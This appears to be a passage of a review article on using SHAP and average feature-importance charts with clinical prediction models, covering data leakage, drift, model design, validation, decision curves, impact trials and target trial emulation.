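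Dietitians who used a malnutrition alert in an American hospital network had to make this kind of judgement. When they doubted a patient's score, they looked at the factors behind it, which is a sensible use of an explanation. Some of the alerts were for patients with a high body mass index, and one dietitian thought these patients probably weren't at high risk and could have waited. The dietitian may have been right, but people with obesity can be malnourished, so some of those alerts may have been correct.

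Clinicians can dismiss a model's advice often enough to cancel its benefits. Jackson and colleagues cite two real deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* summarises an experiment with 223 dermatologists, some of whom relied on the model too much and others too little. Self-reported trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how much they relied on it, and over-reliance and under-reliance appeared at the two extremes of trust. Raising every dermatologist's trust would therefore reduce under-reliance but worsen over-reliance.

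### How little is known about average charts

Nearly all of this evidence is about explanations of single predictions, and much of it involves images. No published experiment seems to have given clinicians a chart of average feature importance and measured whether their decisions got better or worse, so we can only infer how such charts affect bedside decisions.

Jackson and colleagues report that explanations of a single case worked better than "global" explanations, raising performance in one study and agreement with the model's advice in another. But "global" there means information about the model's design and overall performance, so the comparison doesn't test average importance charts. The most direct evidence on those charts is the high rating from Hossain and colleagues' ten clinicians and a criticism in Van Dort and colleagues' review. Four Dutch clinicians looked at several plots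 for a sepsis model, and the complaint about SHAP was that there were "too many dots in the plot", which sounds like a beeswarm plot.

Clinicians' stated preferences for explanations give some idea of how they would use a chart of average feature importance. In eight of the 16 studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, participants wanted information they could act on, and some asked to see the factors that treatment could change. One participant dismissed a history of high blood pressure as useless because nobody can change it. Van Dort and colleagues point out that most of the models and explanations were not designed for this purpose. Mingels (2026) found a similar mismatch when reanalysing interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a model's output, while the experts emphasised the model's technical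 characteristics and performance.

A clinician who has only an average importance chart and wants to know what to change will probably look for the highest-ranked feature that a drug or procedure can alter. Of the *E. coli* model's top five features, age and sex can't be changed, which leaves sepsis, sedation and potassium. The shortened list looks like a treatment plan, but filtering it adds no information about treatment.

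An average chart is also poorly suited to catching a model's mistake about one patient, because it is the same for every patient. For the biased pneumonia model, it would show the same long bar for age whether the patient was 45 or 85. A careful reader might suspect the model, but the chart would not show which patients it was wrong about.

Few developers check how clinicians read their explanation charts before publishing them. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, warns that people without training can misinterpret SHAP explanations, and acknowledges that it did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use them.

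## What are average patterns good for?

An average importance chart describes a model, so it is most useful for checking or changing the model. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* lists four reasons to explain a model: to justify its predictions, control it, improve it and discover something new. Most of the trouble at the bedside comes from using a chart to justify predictions. Charts are more useful for the other three purposes, which are mostly the work of developers, auditors and researchers.

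### Inputs that give away the answer

In 2018, researchers published a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year. Its AUROC was 0.870 on patients from the following year. The paper's text discussed predictors such as chronic diseases and mental illness, but the full ranking of features was in an appendix. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, noted that five of the top six features were common drugs for high blood pressure (lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan). The model was probably finding people who already had the condition but whose records did not yet list it.

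Data leakage occurs when a feature contains information about the outcome that a real user would not have, or would not need a model to interpret. Leakage can account for much of a model's apparent accuracy. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, with an AUROC of 0.76 when the features included mechanical ventilation and 0.64 when they did not. Patients usually go on a ventilator only after they reach intensive care.

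A ranking can help find leaks because a leaked feature is often a very strong predictor. Testing on new patients had not exposed the blood-pressure drugs as a leak, since those patients' records included them too. Developers now catch some leaks by checking rankings before publication. *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* (2026) reports removing eight variables, including the number of days until death or the end of follow-up, after some variables proved suspiciously strong predictors. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* (2026), which covers respiratory disease in children, reports using SHAP to spot a column of notes with phrases such as "wheeze present".

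A person still has to recognise the leak. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues say that no statistical method can, because recognising it depends on knowing when and why each value entered the record. For the *E. coli* model, for example, a reviewer should ask when doctors recorded sepsis, one of the top five features. Sepsis is a reaction to infection, so a diagnosis made after a positive culture would partly reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict.

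Averages can also miss leakage that affects few patients. *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* mentions a model that used a hospital chaplain's blessing to predict death. If few patients received a blessing, its average importance would be low, as it would be for any rare condition. Developers should also rank features by their largest attribution for any single patient.

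### Shortcuts and protected characteristics

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to recognise images from one machine. That machine was in an intensive care unit, so most of its images came from high-risk patients. The model did well at first, but its performance collapsed on X-rays from elsewhere.

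If the model had been built on a table of records, the scanner would have had its own column, and its long bar on an average feature-importance chart would have been easy to notice. Images have no such column, so the model's reliance on the scanner was exposed by external validation, which an average chart cannot replace.

Charts are less reliable for race, sex and other protected characteristics. A long bar for race is a good reason to investigate, but a short or missing bar is little evidence that the model is fair. If a developer deletes the race column, its bar disappears, yet postcode, language and insurance type may carry much of the same information. Algorithms have also identified patients' race from chest X-rays and their sex from photographs of the retina. Developers could also hide unfairness on purpose. Bhattacharjee cites earlier work that made an unfair algorithm look fair by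 exploiting SHAP's use of unrealistic invented patients.

A long bar does not prove unfairness either. Sex ranked first in the *E. coli* model, but women get more *E. coli* urinary infections than men, so ignoring sex might make the predictions worse for both. An auditor has to compare the model's errors between groups to judge fairness. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) similarly concludes from a simulation with synthetic patients that nobody should assume an interpretable model treats groups equitably.

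### Watching for drift

Models can go out of date in two ways. In data drift, the mix of patients changes. In concept drift, similar patients start to have different outcomes, for example because the hospital changes its policy.

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 40,309 visits to Southampton General Hospital's emergency department to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They then tracked the model through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. They also computed average SHAP values for each week. The hospital was admitting a larger share of its patients, which made the SHAP values larger overall, so they rescaled each patient's values to add up to 1.

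Respiration rate and mode of arrival became more important, while the patient's recorded complaint became less so. The computer system had no category for COVID-19 at first, and staff were entering vague complaints such as "unwell adult". These shifts were visible in March 2020, before the AUROC had fallen by a statistically detectable amount. Hospitals can also compute attributions without waiting for outcomes, which would matter more for a model of one-year risk than for one that predicts admission the same day.

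The same property prevents attributions from showing concept drift. If a hospital runs short of beds and starts to admit 20% of a certain kind of patient instead of 30%, the model and its inputs don't change, so neither do the SHAP values, but every prediction for these patients is now 10 percentage points too high. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that falling accuracy with stable attributions points to concept drift. This is sensible, but only the fall in accuracy signals a problem, and they acknowledge that they cannot formally detect concept drift.

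Another suggested use of average patterns is to warn of a new disease. The importance of respiration rate peaked in December 2019, probably because of flu, and again in March 2020. But staff were also recording vital signs for more patients, which could raise its importance by itself. Counting breathless patients would be a simpler way to get that warning.

AUROC can miss drift too. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a similar model on 2016 and 2017 data from a hospital in Western Australia and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than at the start, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day grew from almost none to 7.4 beds. Retraining it every three or six months reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5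 beds.

Williams and colleagues measured drift by comparing each feature's distribution with that in the training data. The two features that drifted most, the presenting complaint and the time since the last emergency visit, both ranked in the top five by SHAP. Using drift and SHAP rankings together seems best, because drift in a feature the model hardly uses is seldom worth retraining for.

### Designing a simpler model

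A complicated model can also help researchers build a simple one. The most thorough recent example is *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, November 2026), which studied falls using the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland. Within a year, 8,489 of them (3.85%) had a fall or a related injury.

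The model they wanted to improve was a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_d x_d)$$

Here $h(t \mid x)$ is the rate of falls at time $t$ among people with features $x$ who have not yet fallen, and $h_0(t)$ is the rate for someone whose features are all zero. The coefficients are easy to read, but the formula assumes that each feature has a straight-line effect on the log scale and that no feature changes another's effect. Researchers have to add curves and interactions by hand, and 100 features have 4,950 possible pairwise interactions.

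Yan and colleagues therefore trained a random survival forest, a version of the random forest for this kind of outcome, which can find curves and interactions by itself. They computed SHAP values for the forest and turned them into recommendations for the Cox model. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, their May 2026 preprint, describes the original rules:

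- Drop a feature if its average importance is close to zero, in both a low-risk and a high-risk group of patients.
- Add a curve if a feature's values and its attributions have a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1, as they would if risk were high at both extremes.
- Split the patients by one feature, such as age above or below 65, and add an interaction with any other feature whose attributions differ significantly between the two groups.

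The team uses the forest only to find candidate terms for the Cox model, not to make predictions for patients. They then refit the Cox model with those terms and test it on the 20% of patients they had set aside.

In the published study, the team started from 59 candidate features and dropped 15 (eight drug classes and seven illnesses). They added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area, and interactions of age with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretics (drugs that make the body lose water). They then repeated the process with all 409 available features and dropped 304.

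| | C-index | Parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 features, plain Cox model | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
| 59 features, with recommendations | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| 409 features, plain Cox model | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
| 409 features, with recommendations | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

The C-index is the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients falls first. Parameters are the numbers the model has to estimate. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

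With 59 features, the improvement was 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007), or about four more pairs in every thousand in the right order, which no clinician would notice. The result with 409 features is more useful. Without the recommendations, the larger model was slightly worse than the small one and badly calibrated, because it had fitted noise. Applying the recommendations removed more than two-thirds of its parameters and improved its accuracy and calibration.

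The plain Cox model is an easy baseline to beat, however. Penalised regression also removes weak features, by shrinking their coefficients towards zero, without a forest or SHAP values. The published study also tested a penalised Cox model, and the improvement over that model is the fairer measure of what SHAP adds. People can help choose features too. In a June 2026 project reported by HospiMedica in *AI Framework Helps Clinicians Create Trustworthy Risk Prediction Tools*, clinicians and AI agents produced strong risk models in three or four rounds of feedback, taking less than eight hours.

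The recommendations also depended on how the team ran the study. The preprint modelled the time to a first fall in 245,614 patients and recommended 221 interactions. Adding them raised the Cox model's C-index from 0.805 to 0.815, which closed two-thirds of the gap to the forest's 0.820. The version submitted to the journal in June had the same figures, but the published version has four interactions. The preprint's rule was probably too generous, because with thousands of patients even a trivial difference between two groups is statistically significant. The preprint also reported gains on two small public data sets, but its confidence intervals there had zero width (0.687 to 0.687 in one case), which is not credible for a test set of about 137 people.

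Dropping a feature is safer here than it would be from a chart alone, because the team checked that predictions did not get worse, but the check covered only predictions. Under the preprint's rules, visual impairment was a feature to drop, probably because few patients had it on record. Poor eyesight still makes people fall, so a falls clinic would be making a serious mistake if it stopped testing eyesight because of this result.

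### Leads for causal research

The preprint also lists patterns that might deserve their own study. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lowered the predicted risk of falling for people under 65 and raised it for older people. Anti-inflammatory painkillers mattered to the predictions for low-risk patients but hardly at all for high-risk ones, which Yan and colleagues describe as an opportunity for early prevention. But people take these painkillers for sore joints, which can cause falls. To find out whether the drugs also cause falls, researchers could compare people who start them with similar people who start another painkiller. Yan and colleagues agree that any intervention would need causal research or a randomised trial first.

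They also report that existing literature supported all of their recommendations, but this is a weak test. The same was true of a list of 221 interactions, most of which were dropped before publication. Thousands of papers link drugs and diseases to falls in older people, so a search will find support for almost any pair.

A misleading pattern can still suggest a useful research question. The pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Using that pattern to decide admissions would have been dangerous, but it suggested that early intensive care was saving the lives of patients with asthma. Researchers could have studied whether other pneumonia patients would benefit from the same care.

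### Does a model need an explanation at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes (models whose workings nobody can follow) and use interpretable models instead. Developers add post hoc explanations, such as SHAP, after training. Rudin argued that if such an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box.

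Rudin is right about debugging, because a reader can inspect every rule in a Cox model with 70 parameters, including the rare ones that an average would hide. She also denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate, and recent results from health records mostly support her. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026) covered 3.5 million Swedes. A neural network with 2,500 predictors had an AUROC of 0.88 for fractures within two years, a version with 35 predictors had 0.87, and Cox models with 35 or 400 predictors did about as well. Images are a harder test of her claim because they have no ready-made predictors for a simple model to use.

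Interpretable models don't solve the causal problem, though. A Cox model fitted to the simulated kidney patients would give insulin a large coefficient, and a clinician could misread it as easily as a SHAP bar. The falls study suggests that Rudin's position is compatible with SHAP, since the post hoc explanation helped build the kind of model she recommends.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam gave a different warning in 2021. They called it a "false hope" that current explanation methods would make AI trustworthy for decisions about individual patients, and recommended rigorous validation instead. Their criticism is of explanations used at the bedside, so it does not count against finding the blood-pressure drugs in an appendix.

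*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (Van Royen, Weerts and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that trust should rest on validation and on impact studies, which test whether using a model helps patients. It adds that people find it hard not to read explanations causally, and the evidence on clinicians supports this. But validation alone would not have been enough for the hypertension model, which had passed a test on the following year's patients. The asthma pattern would probably also have passed in any hospital that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. An impact study might have exposed both problems, but reading a ranking or a coefficient takes a few minutes and puts no patients at risk.

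*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) replies to the critics that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, and colleagues rely on them anyway. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made radiologists more accurate and helped people predict how a model's output would change. The second finding conflicts with Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on neural networks, in which SHAP was about as good as guessing at predicting such changes. Both results could be true of different models and methods, so developers who claim that explanations help people predict their model's output should test this on that model.

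Other defenders rely on ethics and law. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether explainability is necessary, and no trend over time. Opponents of requiring explainability note that doctors prescribe metformin although nobody fully understands how it works. Defenders answer that a drug's effects usually carry over to a new hospital, while a model's accuracy may not. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital made many of its images unusable. Drugs and models do differ in this way, but explaining the model's outputs would not have fixed the lighting. Blackman and Veerapen argue that open information about a model's training data and testing addresses this concern better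 than explanations of its outputs. They also find that many arguments for explainability assume the model would decide alone, when a clinician would normally weigh its output with other evidence.

Several of these disagreements are factual, and studies can settle them. Researchers can fit an interpretable model and a black box to the same data and compare their accuracy. They can plant leaks and shortcuts in a data set, then count how many they find with a feature-importance ranking and how many with external validation. They can also test whether clinicians catch more errors with an explanation than without one, though those tests have had mixed results so far.

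The two sides in the informed consent debate disagree about what an explanation is for. One holds that patients need to know how the model reached its output, the other that they need to know the likely benefits and harms of acting on it. No experiment can settle this. Carriero and colleagues note that the relevant information may differ greatly between patients, clinicians, developers and guideline writers, and Stan and colleagues want every evaluation to name the user, the task and the decision. The developers of the falls model found it useful to know which 304 features to leave out. A patient whose doctor suggests stopping a sleeping tablet would want to know how many falls that prevents, and how much worse people sleep without it.

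## What evidence is needed before a pattern changes care?

A hospital could run the *E. coli* model on every new intensive-care patient and take cultures early from those with a high predicted risk. It would then need evidence that the predictions are good and that using them helps patients. The hospital could instead notice that sedative use ranks among the model's top five features and start sedating patients less. That change relies on a claim about sedation rather than on the predictions, so it needs the same evidence as any other change in treatment.

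Evidence for the first use doesn't support the second. Even if the model predicted infections perfectly in fifty hospitals and a randomised trial showed that early cultures saved lives, those results wouldn't show whether lighter sedation prevents infections.

### Tests for a model that staff will use

A hospital that wants to use the predictions can run these tests roughly from least to most expensive, and drop the model if it fails one.

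| Test | What it answers | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Review of reporting and bias | Can outsiders check how the team built and tested the model? | Some inputs would not exist yet when staff need the prediction, or they give away the outcome |
| External validation | Does the model rank patients well in other places and years? | It does no better than the score doctors already use |
| Calibration | Do 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome? | Risks near the decision threshold are wrong, and updating the model doesn't fix them |
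| Decision-curve analysis | Would acting on the predictions beat treating everyone or no one? | There is no gain at any threshold a clinician would choose |
| Silent running | Does the model work on live data? | Inputs arrive late or missing, or accuracy collapses |
| Early clinical evaluation | Can staff use it safely? | Staff misread it, or it causes new errors |
| Randomised impact study | Do patients do better? | There is harm, or no benefit worth the cost |
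| Monitoring | Does it still work? | Performance falls and nobody can correct it |

### Reporting and risk of bias

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report. It has 27 items, split into 52 parts. One part covers the treatments patients received and how the developers handled them, which a reader would need to know to spot the problem with statins in QRISK3. Another covers the model's intended users and purpose. Collins and colleagues say the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, since a paper can describe a bad method in full.

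Reviewers can judge quality with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it tested the model. One is whether every predictor would have been available when staff needed the prediction. The COVID-19 model that used mechanical ventilation to predict admission to intensive care would probably fail that question.

The evidence should also show whether developers who corrected for a rare outcome recalibrated the model afterwards. The *E. coli* model was trained on balanced groups, so without recalibration it would give a patient with a true risk of 4% a prediction of about 33%. Zhang and colleagues credit the balancing with improving the model's calibration, but it would normally worsen calibration on patients with the real infection rate. A hospital should find out whether the model was recalibrated before relying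 on any of its predicted risks.

Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI has an item about feature importance. Zhang and colleagues link explanations to TRIPOD+AI's items on performance measures and fairness, but those items don't mention explanations. A paper could therefore meet all 52 parts of the TRIPOD+AI checklist and get a good PROBAST+AI rating even if its feature-importance chart changes every time someone refits the model.

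Zhang and colleagues propose three extra checks with rules for failure:

- Global and local explanations must be reproducible and make clinical sense.
- The top features must keep their rank and direction over, for example, 1,000 resampled data sets.
- The top features must have a plausible mechanism.

The stability check is worth adopting, but the plausibility check is not, because it can rule out useful predictors and let through misleading ones, such as insulin in the kidney simulation.

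### Other hospitals and other years

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis warning model that Epic, a maker of hospital record software, had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUROC was 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model sent alerts on 18% of stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

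One good result elsewhere would not have been enough either, because a test covers only particular patients at a particular time. For this reason, Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

Calibration needs to be checked separately because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. If a well-calibrated model's predictions were all doubled, its AUROC would not change, but a surgeon who declined to operate above a predicted risk of 8% would turn away patients whose true risk was just over 4%.

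A new model should also beat the tool it would replace. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026), in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, review machine learning for heart surgery, where surgeons already have regression scores such as EuroSCORE II. In a national database of more than 220,000 patients, the best machine-learning models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, and were no better calibrated. Magouliotis and colleagues also warn about weak comparators. EuroSCORE II substantially underestimates deaths after surgery for a tear in the aorta, so beating it on those patients proves little, and a score built for that operation would be a harder test.

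### Would acting on the predictions be worthwhile?

Decision-curve analysis combines accuracy with the cost of false alarms. The analyst starts with a threshold probability $p_t$, the risk at which a clinician would just be willing to act. A doctor who would take early cultures at a risk of 10%, but not below, accepts nine unnecessary sets of cultures for every infection found. One false alarm therefore costs a ninth of what a true finding is worth. The net benefit is

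$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and a hypothetical model has an AUROC of about 0.75, close to that of the *E. coli* model. The last three columns give net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Of these, infected | Use the model | Culture everyone | Culture no one |
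|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 78 | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| 5% | 600 | 72 | 44 | 32 | 0 |
| 10% | 300 | 56 | 29 | −22 | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 5 | −1 | −314 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, the model finds 56 infections and raises 244 false alarms. Nine false alarms offset one infection found, so 244 false alarms offset about 27. The net result is 29, equivalent to finding 29 infections with no false alarms. A decision curve plots this net figure over a range of thresholds.

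At a threshold of 2%, the model is no better than taking cultures from everyone. Some doctors might well choose a threshold that low, because cultures are cheap and missing an infection is dangerous, and the model would be useless to them. At 30%, it is slightly worse than taking no cultures. It gave 20 patients a risk above 30%, but only 5 of them (25%) had an infection, so the loss comes from poor calibration.

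The result therefore depends on a threshold that comes from clinicians and patients, not from the data. Papers often report a wide range of thresholds without discussing which ones make sense. *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* reports that its model of clotting problems caused by the antibiotic was useful at thresholds from 38% to 90%. At 90%, a false alarm counts nine times as much as a missed case. That might suit stopping a life-saving drug, but it makes no sense for ordering another blood test.

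Decision curves also assume that acting on a true positive helps the patient. If early cultures made no difference to patients, the calculated net benefit at the 10% threshold would still be 29.

### Silent running and first use

In silent running, the model makes predictions for current patients, but staff don't see its output. The team can then check whether the software receives each value in time, how many alerts staff would have had in a shift, and how accurate the predictions were. Many such problems don't show up in research records. For example, a laboratory result dated 8:00 may not have reached the computer until 11:00, so a warning that appeared to come at 8:00 would really come three hours later.

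A Toronto children's hospital tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys on ultrasound without using its predictions in care. The model's AUROC fell from about 0.90 in development to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team could look for the cause, and no child had been treated because of a bad prediction.

Silent running also gives the hospital its last chance to measure the model's accuracy before clinicians act on the predictions, which can affect the outcomes.

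The next test is a small study in which staff do see the predictions. DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline for such studies, covers safety and human factors, meaning how people use the system. Researchers might watch whether nurses notice the alert, what they think it means and what they do next. If the screen will include a feature chart, this is the time to check whether staff misread it as treatment advice, and to remove it if they do.

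### Do patients do better?

A model can stay accurate after a hospital introduces it without helping patients. It can even become more accurate by doing harm, as in the radiotherapy example. At the 10% threshold, the invented model flags 56 of the 80 infected patients. If doctors would have taken early cultures from 40 of them anyway and act on half of the other 16 alerts, the model leads to early treatment for 8 more patients. If early treatment saves one life for every 20 infected patients who get it, the model saves 0.4 lives per 1,000 patients. The model's accuracy affects only the number of infected patients it flags. Getting doctors to act on every alert would double the benefit without any change to the model.

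A randomised impact study tests whether using a model's predictions changes patient outcomes. The hospital randomly decides which patients, doctors or wards get the predictions, then compares outcomes between the groups. If the predictions come with an explanation, the trial tests both together, and a third group with predictions alone would show whether the explanation helps.

Such trials can show a benefit. In 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues published a trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. A model read each patient's electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and warned the physician if the risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk recordings,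 who also received more intensive care in the alert group, as one would expect if the alerts worked. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so a second trial would be useful.

Other trials have found little benefit. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* describes a randomised study at a hospital in St. Louis, where clinicians in a remote support centre review patients having surgery. The researchers had trained their models on data from about 110,000 earlier patients. Clinicians saw the models' predictions for only some patients before making their own forecasts. Bradley Fritz and colleagues reported in 2024 that the predictions did not significantly improve the clinicians' forecasts of death or kidney injury. A model is unlikely to change care if it doesn't change what clinicians expect.

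### CARES-ML in Singapore

Singapore General Hospital introduced CARES-ML in June 2023, before the model's trial was finished. CARES-ML predicts death within 30 days of surgery and the need for more than 24 hours in intensive care. The hospital's *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient’s surgery risk* (2023) reported over 90% accuracy in testing. That figure is weak evidence of how well the model predicts, because most patients survive surgery and a model that predicted no deaths could match it.

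Thai and Lum (2026) interviewed 27 nurses and doctors at the hospital between February and August 2025, about two years after the launch. Staff thought the model was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. The instructions for what to do with a result were unclear, and the risks were too generic to add much to their own judgement. Using the model had become a procedure to complete. Staff also found the inputs opaque and noted that there was little evidence the model improved outcomes. Training was inconsistent, and nobody was sure whose job it was to act on the score.

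These are the views of people at one pre-admission centre, and they can't show whether patients benefited. They do suggest where the process from prediction to care fails. A feature chart might help with the opaque inputs, but it wouldn't address the main complaint, which is that staff have no agreed action to take when a patient is scored "high risk".

Singapore General Hospital's *AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks* acknowledges that conclusive studies of whether such models improve outcomes are still lacking, and announces a randomised trial. According to *Protocol for the impact of machine learning-based clinician decision support algorithims* (Ong, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024), the trial will randomly assign 9,200 patients having planned surgery to two equal groups. Staff will see the risk level for only one group, and the main outcome is death around the time of surgery.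 Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care*, gives December 2027 as the planned completion date.

Even 9,200 patients may be too few. If 1% of the control group died, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the model roughly halved the number of deaths. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected. The same staff may also care for both groups, so habits they pick up from the scores could spread to patients whose scores they can't see.

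### How many models get this far?

Most published models never reach a patient. *Research on machine learning-based clinical prediction models* counted 8,619 publications on such models by May 2025. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) found 56 models that clinicians or patients were using, described in 37 publications from 2010 to 2023. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Saelmans and colleagues included ordinary regression models but left out models that diagnose an existing disease, and hospitals use some models that are never written up this way. Still, the share used in care is probably very small.

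| Stage | Share of models or studies |
|---|---|
| New model tested on outside patients in the same paper | 16% of 119 studies (July 2020) |
| Model in use, with external validation | 27% of 56 |
| Model in use, with calibration checked in development | 32% of 56 |
| Model in use, with some study of its impact | 64% of 56 |
| Model in use, later updated | 13% of 56 |

The first row comes from *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, and the others come from Saelmans and colleagues, with the 64% counted from their list of models. More recent reviews of single topics are no more encouraging. For example, *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* (August 2026) found 46 models for one fairly narrow problem. The models had a high risk of bias and little independent external validation.

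Hospitals seem to skip external validation, since more than twice as many of the 56 models had an impact study as had an external validation. The impact studies were mostly weak. Nine models had before-and-after comparisons, ten had retrospective studies, and three had pilots. Most of the rest had studies labelled only "prospective", and none had a study labelled as randomised. In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed over the same period, such as new staff or a mild flu season, can look like an effect of the model.

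Saelmans and colleagues conclude that the impact studies generally showed that the models could improve care. That conclusion is too generous, given the studies' designs and the review's own finding that 86% of the publications had a high risk of bias. Hospitals that tried a model and gave it up are also less likely to have published.

### From a pattern to a recommendation

The other route starts with a claim about treatment. "Start vasopressin earlier" is a good example, because time since shock onset was the top feature in the chart for the OVISS treatment rule.

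The claim can't be tested as it stands, because "earlier" could mean after fewer hours of shock, at a lower dose of norepinephrine or before more organs fail. Each meaning would give a nurse a different instruction, and the OVISS rule started the drug earlier than doctors did in all three senses. Someone has to choose one meaning and restate the claim as a causal question that specifies the patients, the alternatives and the outcome. The cut-offs here come from the VASSPR trial.

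| Part of the question | "Start earlier" |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with septic shock whose norepinephrine dose has just reached 0.1 µg/kg/min |
| Comparison | Start vasopressin now, or wait and start it only if the dose reaches 0.4 |
| Main outcome | Death from any cause within 28 days |
| Harms | Loss of blood supply to the fingers, toes or gut |
| Subgroups, chosen in advance | Lactate above or below 2 mmol/L; kidney injury or none at the start |

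Many patterns should not be pursued further because they involve factors that staff cannot simply change, such as age or the length of an operation. Others need no new research because trials have already tested the relevant treatment, such as lowering cholesterol.

Researchers have often gone straight from records to a claim about the best treatment. *From Average to Individual*, a newsletter article for intensive-care staff, describes the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis from past records. Patients did better when their doctors' decisions matched the system's advice. Critics replied that the evaluation could not detect confounding in the records, and that using the system could seriously harm patients. According to the article, any such rule is a hypothesis until a prospective trial has tested the rule itself, and almost no machine-learned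 treatment rule in intensive care has been tested this way.

### Emulating a trial with old records

A target trial emulation uses past records to imitate the randomised trial that researchers would like to run. They first write that trial's protocol, as in the table, and then follow it as closely as the records allow. This prevents some serious mistakes, especially in choosing when follow-up starts.

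Suppose 1,000 patients reach a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, and vasopressin has no effect at all. 600 of them improve without ever reaching 0.4, and 10% of these die. The other 400 get worse and reach 0.4, and 60% of these die. Overall, 30% die. Suppose also that half of the doctors start vasopressin at 0.1 and the other half wait until 0.4. In a simple comparison, 30% of the early starters die, compared with 60% of the late starters. Starting early seems to halve the death rate, although the drug does nothing, because the late starters are only the patients who got worse, while the early starters also include patients who would have improved anyway.

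The emulated trial avoids this by comparing strategies from the moment each patient reaches 0.1. "Wait until 0.4" then includes the patients who recovered without needing vasopressin, and the result is 30% for both strategies.

A patient who reaches 0.1 and hasn't yet had vasopressin could belong to either strategy, so analysts enter a copy of the patient in both groups. They drop a copy once the patient's care departs from its strategy, and give extra weight to similar patients who remain. This works only if the records show why doctors started the drug. If the records have gaps like those in the OVISS data, the early strategy could still look better than it is.

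Researchers can test for this. They can use the same data and methods to emulate a trial whose answer is already known, such as VASST, and see whether they get a similar result. They should also stop if:

- hardly any patients followed one of the strategies
- the benefit disappears when "now" means within three hours instead of one
- the confidence interval rules out any benefit large enough to matter

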